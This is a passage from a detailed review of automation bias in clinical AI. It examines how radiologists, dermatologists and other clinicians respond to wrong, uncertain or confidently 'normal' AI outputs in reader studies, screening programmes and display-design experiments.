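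A missing lesion prompt differs from a missing uncertainty flag because it is itself the AI's answer, meaning the AI found nothing suspicious there. A flag indicates how far to trust that answer. The AI in these studies had no uncertainty flags, so readers saw all its errors without a warning, including any where it had been close to giving a different answer.

A system with flags could have marked some of the 14 missed cancers as doubtful, such as those that scored just below the cut-off for a prompt, and readers might then have found more of them. Readers might have searched the images of the remaining cancers even less, because the lack of both a prompt and a flag suggested that they were normal, or they might have searched more because the flags on other cases had made them wary. The 39% doesn't show which is more likely, but it is the baseline against which a study of the second claim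 would measure any change.

Moving the threshold for prompts only partly solves the problem. Taib and colleagues recommend that companies reduce missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts, but they also warn against adding prompts because they take extra time to read. With the same AI, a lower threshold catches more cancers only by producing more prompts, and the same trade-off limits uncertainty flags.

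Errors can also become more common without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a change after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. An update could also make the AI more confident on cases it gets wrong, so that it stops flagging some of its errors.

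### Dermatologists who kept their answers

Clinicians were much harder to mislead in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 223 dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw simulated AI advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. The researchers made its advice wrong on five images.

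The advice always fell 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so wrong advice looked about as confident as right advice, and it carried no warning. All five errors were confident in that sense, although the researchers created them for the experiment, which they ran in 2023, rather than taking them from a real AI.

When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 readings, or 85.6%. This figure leaves out readings in which the first answer was already wrong, so it isn't the catch rate for all wrong advice.

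| AI's advice | Readings | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 2,853 (67%) | 2,986 (70%) |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 569 (51%) | 490 (44%) |

The dermatologists' catch rate, the share of images they got right after wrong advice, was 44%, compared with 51% on the same images before the advice. Wrong advice hurt their performance too, but much less than it hurt the mammography readers'. The dermatologists had about 86% as many right answers as before, while the equivalent for the mammography readers, based on their median sensitivities, was about 55%.

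The dermatologists also resisted good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 readings, or 10%. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice somewhat more often, in 14% of readings. The scoring may explain part of this difference. An answer on a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was 61 or higher, so someone who moved from 65 to 60 after wrong advice was counted as giving up a right answer, even though they had barely changed their mind.

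Still, the figures give little sign that the dermatologists could tell right advice from wrong, although they did move slightly further toward the advice when it was right. They mostly kept their first answers, and their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI every time would have given them 79%.

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its right advice, but they also kept fewer of their own right answers when it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less. A flag could help a group like this if it made them take unflagged advice more seriously, because they missed far more right answers by ignoring right advice than by accepting wrong advice. However, they would then also be more likely to accept wrong advice that the AI hadn't flagged.

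### What might explain the difference

The order of events is one likely explanation. The dermatologists had committed to an answer moments before they saw the AI's, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. The mammography readers had also worked without AI, but six weeks earlier. When they returned, the prompts were on screen from the start, so they had no fresh opinion to defend.

The tasks also differ. A dermatologist shown a picture of one mole already knows where to look, so wrong advice can change only the diagnosis, whereas a screening reader has to find the cancer first. If the reader stops searching early because the AI marked nothing, they never form a suspicion to weigh against its answer. This would fit the Swedish finding that radiologists seldom gave up a strong suspicion but often gave up a weak one.

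An experiment with eye doctors suggests that answering first isn't the only protection. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* (Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues, 2025), 45 ophthalmologists graded 120 retinal photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they graded them again while seeing a simulated AI's answers, 30% of which were wrong.

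When the AI's advice was wrong, the ophthalmologists did not do significantly worse than on their first reading. They were right on 47.9% of those images, compared with 63.9% when the AI was right. They also took longer when the AI was wrong (9.3 seconds compared with 8.5), which suggests that some noticed the disagreement and reconsidered without a flag.

This result is weaker evidence of resistance to the wrong advice than it appears. The second reading came after practice on the same photographs, and any improvement from practice could have hidden harm from the advice. The wrong answers were also only one grade away from the right ones, which made them less damaging but harder to recognise. Trainees seem to have relied heavily on the AI, since they were right on 66.5% of images when it was right and 41.5% when it was wrong, compared with 62.3% and 52.7% for specialists.

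First impressions of the AI may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

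Those gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with right advice rather than no advice. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 50% on their own, for example, half of the 60-point gap would be the benefit of right suggestions. But clinicians who use a good AI in practice also see an early run of right answers, and unflagged outputs are right even more often than the AI's outputs as a whole. The dermatologists had more reason for doubt, because they heard at the start that the AI was wrong about one time in five.

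Experience usually helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, moderately experienced readers fell between the other two groups. They rated scans with a false aneurysm "unremarkable" in 18 of 30 readings without AI and 14 of 30 with it. Yet the readers who lost so much sensitivity in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists reading mammograms followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

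### When uncertainty scores are visible

The 2026 blood cell study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing uncertainty flags, because its five experts saw an uncertainty score with every prediction. They first rated how much they agreed with each prediction. Then they saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain, and said whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

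The 12 agreements with wrong predictions came from 30 responses, 15 to predictions with high uncertainty and 15 to confident errors. Wang and colleagues report only the total, so the agreements could have been mostly with the uncertain predictions, mostly with the confident errors, or evenly split.

| Possible split of the 12 agreements | High uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts followed the scores closely | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
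| Experts followed the scores partly | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Experts ignored the scores | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

In the first row, the scores protected experts from every doubtful error, but the experts accepted most of the confident ones. In the last row, the scores made no difference. Even the first row wouldn't prove that low scores caused the experts to accept confident errors. If the cells were hard to tell apart, the experts might have made the same mistakes without the scores, or without the AI.

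Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. The 12 agreements show that experts can accept wrong predictions when an uncertainty score is visible, but not whether the scores made this more or less common.

The explanations helped where the score was already informative. They tended to raise experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For confident errors, the effect was mixed. In four of 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in a wrong prediction. All four times, the expert said the model's uncertainty was in the same parts of the image that they had doubts about.

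Wang and colleagues treat this agreement as partly reassuring, but it may be a risk of explaining uncertainty. An expert who sees that the model has identified the difficult part of an image may conclude that it has dealt with that part, especially if the model's overall uncertainty is low. Four responses are too few to show how common this is.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's interpretation of a mammogram is. The system had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, which means that about one in 19 negative results was wrong. These figures can't show whether radiologists check a mammogram less carefully when the system presents its interpretation as reliable.

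## Tags on confident cases in breast cancer screening

Some breast screening programmes use an AI that tags an exam "normal" when it is confident that there is no cancer, warns the radiologist when it is confident that something is suspicious, and leaves the rest unmarked. The developers call this decision referral, because the AI refers the doubtful decisions to a radiologist. An unmarked exam is therefore a case flagged as uncertain, and a cancer in an exam tagged "normal" is a confident error.

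Researchers have studied these systems in ordinary screening, on far more patients than a reader study can include. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below randomly assigned radiologists to see the same AI with or without its tags. The studies in working screening programmes ran between 2021 and early 2024, and most of their results appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the findings are older than their publication dates suggest.

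### Two thresholds and the exams between them

Leibig and colleagues proposed decision referral in 2022 and simulated it with two thresholds, as described earlier. They set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of the known cancers in the tuning data scored above it. If that share was 97%, about 3% of those cancers scored low enough for a "normal" tag. The table shows how the choice of share affected results at the two screening sites not used in development, with the upper threshold held constant. Changes are in percentage points, relative to a single radiologist without AI.

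| Known cancers above the lower threshold | Exams correctly tagged normal | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| 97% | 63.0% | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| 98% | 53.1% | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| 99% | 44.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

With a stricter threshold, the AI tags fewer exams and misses fewer cancers, but radiologists have more exams to read and raise more false alarms on them.

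The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every "normal" tag, which amounts to complete complacency on tagged exams. Since the combination still performed better, complacency may be tolerable if the AI is accurate enough on the exams it tags. However, the data included only cancers detected at screening, not interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, often because the original readers saw nothing. The simulation therefore can't show how many exams from women with interval cancers the AI would have wrongly tagged as normal.

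Leibig and colleagues also decided not to show radiologists the AI's prediction on unmarked exams, in case it misled them. A later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports that choice, because showing middling probabilities did harm.

An AI's uncertainty may be a better basis than its suspicion score for deciding which exams to refer to radiologists. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. Their AI measured its uncertainty separately, as the entropy of its score for the most suspicious region. They used 41,469 Dutch screening exams from 2003 to 2018, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests; otherwise, two radiologists decided.

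The AI was certain about 38% of the exams. The combination found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, almost the same as standard double reading (6.7 and 23.9). The AI was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when it was certain. It scored a randomly chosen exam with cancer higher than a randomly chosen exam without cancer 96% of the time among certain exams and 87% of the time among uncertain ones.

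Cancer was no more common in exams rated uncertain (8.6 cases per 1,000) than in those rated certain (9.8 per 1,000), so a radiologist would be wrong to read this kind of flag as a sign of disease.

Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the exams the AI was less certain about. Referral therefore gives radiologists the exams that they, too, are more likely to misread, which helps explain why the simulation saved work without finding more cancers. Among the cancers that screening had detected, the AI confidently called one exam normal, that of a 52-year-old woman. One of her two original radiologists had also called it normal.

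The simulation used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier without AI. Radiologists who knew that the AI had handled the clearer exams alone might read the remaining ones differently. According to Allegretto, the researchers are planning a prospective study.

### Tags in the German screening programme

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied decision referral in everyday care. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI came from Vara, a Berlin company that had funded Leibig and colleagues' simulation. Vara staff took part in both studies. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each exam independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the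 woman.

The AI assessed every exam, but its results appeared only in Vara's viewing software. Radiologists could choose between that viewer and their usual one for each exam. Eisemann and colleagues put an exam in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists filed the report from the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither did. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one radiologist used the AI viewer.

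The AI tagged 56.7% of exams "normal" and had a warning ready for another 1.5%, which left about 42% unmarked. The "normal" tags appeared in the worklist, before the radiologist opened the exam. The viewer also had a tab that listed only the tagged exams, for faster reading. A warning appeared only after the radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for unmarked ones and 99 seconds for those with a warning. These differences don't show how much the tags changed radiologists' behaviour, because the researchers could not measure reading times in the other viewers. Mammograms that an AI confidently rates normal are probably quick to read anyway, as low-scoring chest radiographs were in the South Korean study. The 99 seconds probably also include two looks at the same exam, before and after the warning.

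Eisemann and colleagues write that the tags let radiologists allocate their time better. Radiologists spent less time on tagged exams than on untagged ones, but the study can't show whether they spent more time on untagged exams than they would have without the AI.

### Radiologists who switched viewers

Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and this distorted the comparison between the groups. Some read all the tagged exams in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once until an update during the study, and because annotations from one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference. As a result, the AI group had more easy exams, with 59.4% rated "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group.

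The researchers had to replace their original analysis with overlap weighting. They first estimated *e*, the probability that an exam would be in the AI group, given its two radiologists and whether the AI had rated it normal. They then weighted each exam in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each exam in the control group by *e*.

Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 tagged and 1,000 untagged exams, using the AI viewer for 900 of the tagged exams and 300 of the untagged ones. Tagged exams then make up 75% of the exams they read with the viewer (the AI group) but only 12.5% of those they read without it (the control group).

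| | Exams in AI group | Weighted | Exams in control group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal (*e* = 0.9) | 900 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Not tagged (*e* = 0.3) | 300 | 210 | 700 | 210 |

After weighting, tagged exams make up 30% of both groups. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer receive little weight, because they provide hardly any exams for comparison.

Weighting made a large difference to the results. Before weighting, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Afterwards the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, so detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). Weighting also lowered the AI group's recall rate from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000, which moved it from clearly above the control group's rate to slightly below it (38.4 before weighting and 38.3 after).

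The researchers checked the method on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval was wide, from −9.9% to 11.6%. Weighting also can't correct for differences between exams that neither the tag nor the choice of radiologists captures.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients may be smaller than the rise in detection.

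### How radiologists handled the warnings

Most of the gain in detection probably came from the warnings, not the tags. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 warnings on exams they had just judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose warnings were accepted had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole difference in detection rate between the groups, which was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed these 204 cancers without the warnings, but each exam had two readers, so the other reader may have judged some of these exams suspicious anyway.

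Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Some of those rejections probably spared women a needless recall, while others may have missed a chance to find a cancer early. Only follow-up can show how many of each there were.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, measured how long it takes to deal with such warnings. Their study, GEMINI, included 10,889 women in north-east Scotland in 2023. Radiologists first read every exam in the usual way, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against a recall but the AI favoured one, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions outlined, while a researcher timed them with a stopwatch.

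This happened for 1,345 exams, about one in eight. The senior readers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The table leaves out ten exams without a recorded time.

| Time for the extra look | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |

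Nearly two thirds of the extra looks took 30 seconds or less, compared with about a minute for an average routine read. Readers could often be quick because they had information that the AI lacked. In 54% of the exams they dismissed, they saw from earlier mammograms that the area hadn't changed. In another 30%, the outlined area looked benign.

The recall rate rose with reading time, but readers spend longer on areas that worry them, so the rise doesn't show that looking longer helped them find more. Some of the cases they dismissed quickly may also have been cancers, and de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to find out.

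In PRAIM, in Germany, 24% of the warnings that radiologists saw led to a recall and 9% to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 4% and 0.8% in GEMINI, in Scotland. The Scottish readers may have become quicker to dismiss warnings because so few proved right, as the students in the alarm experiments did. But equally careful readers would also recall fewer women if fewer of the warnings were justified. In both studies, the AI was confident about the disease it flagged, so the results show how radiologists deal with needless alerts rather than how they treat an uncertain output.

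### Cancers in exams tagged "normal"

Radiologists have good reason to relax when the AI tags an exam as normal. In the PRAIM study, they found cancer in about one in 5,800 of these exams (45 of 262,055), compared with one in 70 of the others. A radiologist reading only tagged exams could go weeks without finding a cancer.

If radiologists checked these exams less because of the tag, they should have found fewer of the cancers in them. The AI also rated the exams in the control group, where the radiologists' viewer did not show its results, so the two groups can be compared. The figures below are calculated from the unweighted counts in the PRAIM paper. Eisemann and colleagues do not make this comparison.

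| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Exams the AI rated normal** | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |
| **All other exams** | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Recalled | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Cancers found | 1,659 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 (12.5 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in the exams rated normal, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. Complacency could explain this gap. That would fit the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed. But the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty.

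The AI group recalled slightly more women from tagged exams, which seems to be evidence against carelessness, since less careful radiologists should recall fewer. However, the group also recalled more women from the other exams, and the warnings explain only about half a percentage point of that difference. The radiologists who used the AI viewer most may simply recall more women than their colleagues do, and they may still have been more lenient on tagged exams than they usually are.

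Eisemann and colleagues suggest that "normal" tags may exploit automation bias, because a radiologist who trusts the tag is less likely to recall a healthy woman. The same trust would make the radiologist less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI had missed.

Selection could explain the gap even if radiologists weren't complacent. A radiologist who noticed something on a tagged exam had the same practical reasons as before to finish the report in the usual software. If the other radiologist wasn't using the AI viewer either, the exam and any cancer found on it counted towards the control group. Even a few such exams would matter when the totals are 20 and 25.

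Other features of the study could have hidden complacency. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the tag in the worklist before they switched viewers, so they did not read those exams entirely without AI. In most of the AI group, one of the two radiologists worked without the AI viewer and could catch what a complacent colleague missed.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The table counts only cancers found at screening, so radiologists may have found fewer in the AI group's tagged exams because fewer were present. If the tag led radiologists to overlook cancers, a larger share of women with tagged exams should have been diagnosed with cancer before their next screening than of women with the same AI rating in the control group.

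Eisemann and colleagues promised an analysis after two to three years of follow-up. The last women in PRAIM had their exams in February 2023, so enough time has passed. Searches of PubMed, the web and the news in October 2026 found no published results.

### Interval cancers in a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial has already counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. This avoids the problem of radiologists choosing which exams to read with AI.

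The AI gave each exam in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Sending an exam to a single reader because of its low score resembles a "normal" tag, and that reader had no colleague to catch an oversight. But the design differs from decision referral because the AI scored every exam instead of leaving uncertain ones unmarked.

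There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. Lund University describes this as 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

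Severe complacency on low-risk exams would probably have raised the number of interval cancers, so the result is fairly reassuring about the system as a whole. But the total combines low-risk and high-risk exams, and a benefit in one category can hide harm in the other. Suppose 50 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group came from exams the AI would have rated low-risk. If complacency had raised that number to 60 while the AI's help with high-risk exams cut the other 43 to 22, the total would be 82, the same as in the AI group.

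A planned analysis could separate the two. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers will run the same AI on the standard group's exams, then compare the two groups separately for low-risk and high-risk exams. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original mammograms.

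This will be a much better test of complacency than the PRAIM counts, but it will leave one ambiguity. Low-risk exams had one reader in the AI group and two in the standard group. If the AI group turns out to have missed more cancers in these exams, the cause could be the loss of the second reader rather than less careful reading by the remaining one.

### Exams that no radiologist reads

Screening programmes can also avoid complacency on tagged exams by not having radiologists read them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Vara announced European certification in September 2026 for an AI that reports exams it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads each of the other exams. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* adds that a monitoring system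 returns a site to full radiologist reading if the AI's performance signals move outside set limits.

Vara cites PRAIM as part of the evidence for this system. But Constantin points out that PRAIM tested a different arrangement, in which radiologists read the tagged exams too. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would have been 16.7% higher and the recall rate 15.0% lower than in the control group. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with tagged exams to find 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across all exams in the group.

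A Spanish trial of a similar arrangement had a less favourable result for recalls. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI handled the low-risk exams, about two thirds of the total, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, this raised detection by 15% but also raised recalls by nearly 15%. The exams of all 31,301 women went through both processes in parallel, so the comparison doesn't depend on which exams radiologists chose to read with AI.

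Complacency could also bias the PRAIM calculation. In that calculation, the cancers missed by leaving tagged exams unread are the 20 that radiologists found in them. But the radiologists were working with the tags. If the tags led them to overlook other cancers, careful readers would have found more, perhaps the 36 expected from the control group's rate. The extra 16 would be few compared with the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted warnings, but they would nearly double the estimated number of cancers missed by not reading tagged exams.

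## Display formats and reading orders meant to keep clinicians checking

Where clinicians still read every case, designers can try to keep them checking the AI's answers by changing how its confidence appears, what the screen shows on a flagged case, when the AI's answer appears, and what help clinicians get in checking it.

The evidence comes from experiments with AI designs from before 2025, and some of the experiments tested members of the public instead of clinicians. Only one experiment, which used wildlife photographs, showed people the same AI answers with and without a notice of unreliability.

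### Percentages and frequencies

People often misread percentages, so a designer might express an AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "72 out of 100". A clearer format should help people reject doubtful answers and accept reliable ones. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested this with 50 people, none of them trained in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person judged 15 images of skin lesions, three of them melanomas and the rest harmless moles. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer in one of four randomly assigned displays, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images.

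The last column of the table covers images where the AI was wrong and the participant's first answer was right.

| Display | Example | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | Answer only | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 82 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 72 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign | 12 of 21 (57%) |

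Calibration lowered the AI's average confidence on these images from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy. Participants who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was high than when it was low, but those who saw either kind of percentage were not. No display protected participants from wrong answers, and the differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

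The result for frequencies is promising, but only about a dozen people saw each display, and the analysis apparently treated answers from the same person as independent, so a few people could have produced the pattern.

The frequency display also showed a different number from the percentage. If a calibrated AI is 72% confident that each of 100 lesions is benign, it calls all 100 benign and is right about 72 times. Cao and colleagues instead applied the 72% twice, which gave 51. By the same method, 90% confidence becomes 81 and 60% becomes 36, so the final numbers are further apart than the percentages. Participants may have responded to that wider gap rather than to the frequency format.

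A sentence with two numbers probably takes longer to read than a percentage, but the main results do not report times for each display. Participants did not rate the frequencies as easier to understand. They were right on only 53% of images before seeing the AI's answer, so they had more reason to defer to it than a dermatologist would.

### Graded marks and yes-or-no marks

A yes-or-no mark looks the same whether the AI's score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. A graded mark varies in size or colour with the score, which should stop readers from giving weak and strong marks equal weight.

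In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues studied eight breast-screening readers at two British centres. The readers used older detection software that drew larger prompts where it found stronger evidence of cancer. The table shows how often they recalled women whose largest prompt marked a possible mass.

| | Small prompt | Large prompt |
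|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly prompted | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Women without cancer | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |

Readers recalled more women when the prompt was large, but its size may not have been the reason. Larger prompts tend to mark more obvious lesions, and the readers had already examined the mammograms before they saw any prompts. The study also did not compare the graded prompts with prompts of equal size. If size did influence readers, grading prompts by size would make a small prompt on a real cancer easier to dismiss.

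A laboratory experiment compared the two kinds of mark directly. People without medical training searched for clusters of dots of a particular colour and found more of them when the marks showed how likely each target was. Dots are much simpler than mammograms, so this is only weak evidence about radiologists.

An experiment with veterinary radiologists shows how strongly a yes-or-no mark can influence experts. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 of them to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. The triangle meant "finding present", not "uncertain". Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings it scored at 55–59%, but 48% of those it scored at 60–65%.

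A few extra points of confidence hardly justify that jump, so the triangle itself probably changed many answers, even with the percentage beside it. An uncertainty flag could similarly make a case just above its threshold look much safer than one just below it, although the AI is almost equally likely to be wrong on both. Adding a percentage may not correct that impression.

A middle category, such as "doubt" for a possible fracture, would replace one large step between labels with two smaller ones, but it doesn't necessarily make readers look more closely. In the head CT study by Finck and colleagues, radiologists spent no longer on scans labelled "inconclusive" than they did without AI.

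### A warning on the answer, or no answer

When the AI flags a case as uncertain, the screen can show its answer with a warning, or withhold the answer and display a notice that the decision is left to the clinician. Withholding should stop clinicians from adopting wrong answers, but it also hides correct ones.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared these options in an experiment with 198 people recruited online, who judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI was too uncertain to decide on any of the 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its answer was right on half. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four displays, which either showed or hid the AI's answer and either included or omitted a notice that the AI had deferred. The table shows how often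 participants were right, with the last column calculated from the published averages.

| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The last column compares the same AI answers with and without an uncertainty flag. The flag raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. Showing the flag and also hiding the answer raised accuracy by about three more points.

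Seeing the AI's answer without a notice lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often participants already agreed with the AI. Without any information from the AI, participants agreed with it on about 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so there were fewer judgments for a correct answer to change.

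The notice helped even when participants saw nothing else from the AI. The researchers suspect that people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people looked. They also warn that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding AI predictions from 259 American clinicians. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, the lung disease COPD, or any combination of these, and the AI scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100.

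Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the scores or a version that replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the 28 scores selected to be withheld, almost all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
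| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the needless treatments that wrong scores caused, but not the missed treatments. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed about 11 more when the AI deferred than when they had no AI.

Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. They had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but Jabbour and colleagues can't be sure that everyone remembered or fully understood. Or the scores still on screen may have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure beside a deferral on pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. In the wildlife experiment, participants had only one question to answer about each photograph, so a partly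 hidden result could not mislead them in this way.

If the remaining scores are the problem, the system could hide all of them whenever one is doubtful, but clinicians would then lose useful information. Training might help too. Among clinicians who had used decision support tools before, the share of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare subgroups.

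Everyone treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. It can't explain why withholding scores failed to reduce missed treatments compared with showing the scores, because the researchers assigned those two displays at random. The experiment also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. In the 1,000-case example, withholding would hide every flagged output, even though 65% of them are right.

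No group of clinicians saw a wrong score with a warning attached, so it remains untested whether clinicians do better with a flagged answer or with no answer.

### An independent first read

Another approach is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to search the image themselves and the AI's answer can't influence what they notice. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, American regulators required radiologists using older detection software to interpret digital mammograms before looking at the software's marks. The warnings in PRAIM also appeared after the radiologist's own interpretation.

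Fogliato and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test this order. Eleven of the veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them.

| | AI shown at once | First read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement where the AI marked a finding | 71% | 65% |
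| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

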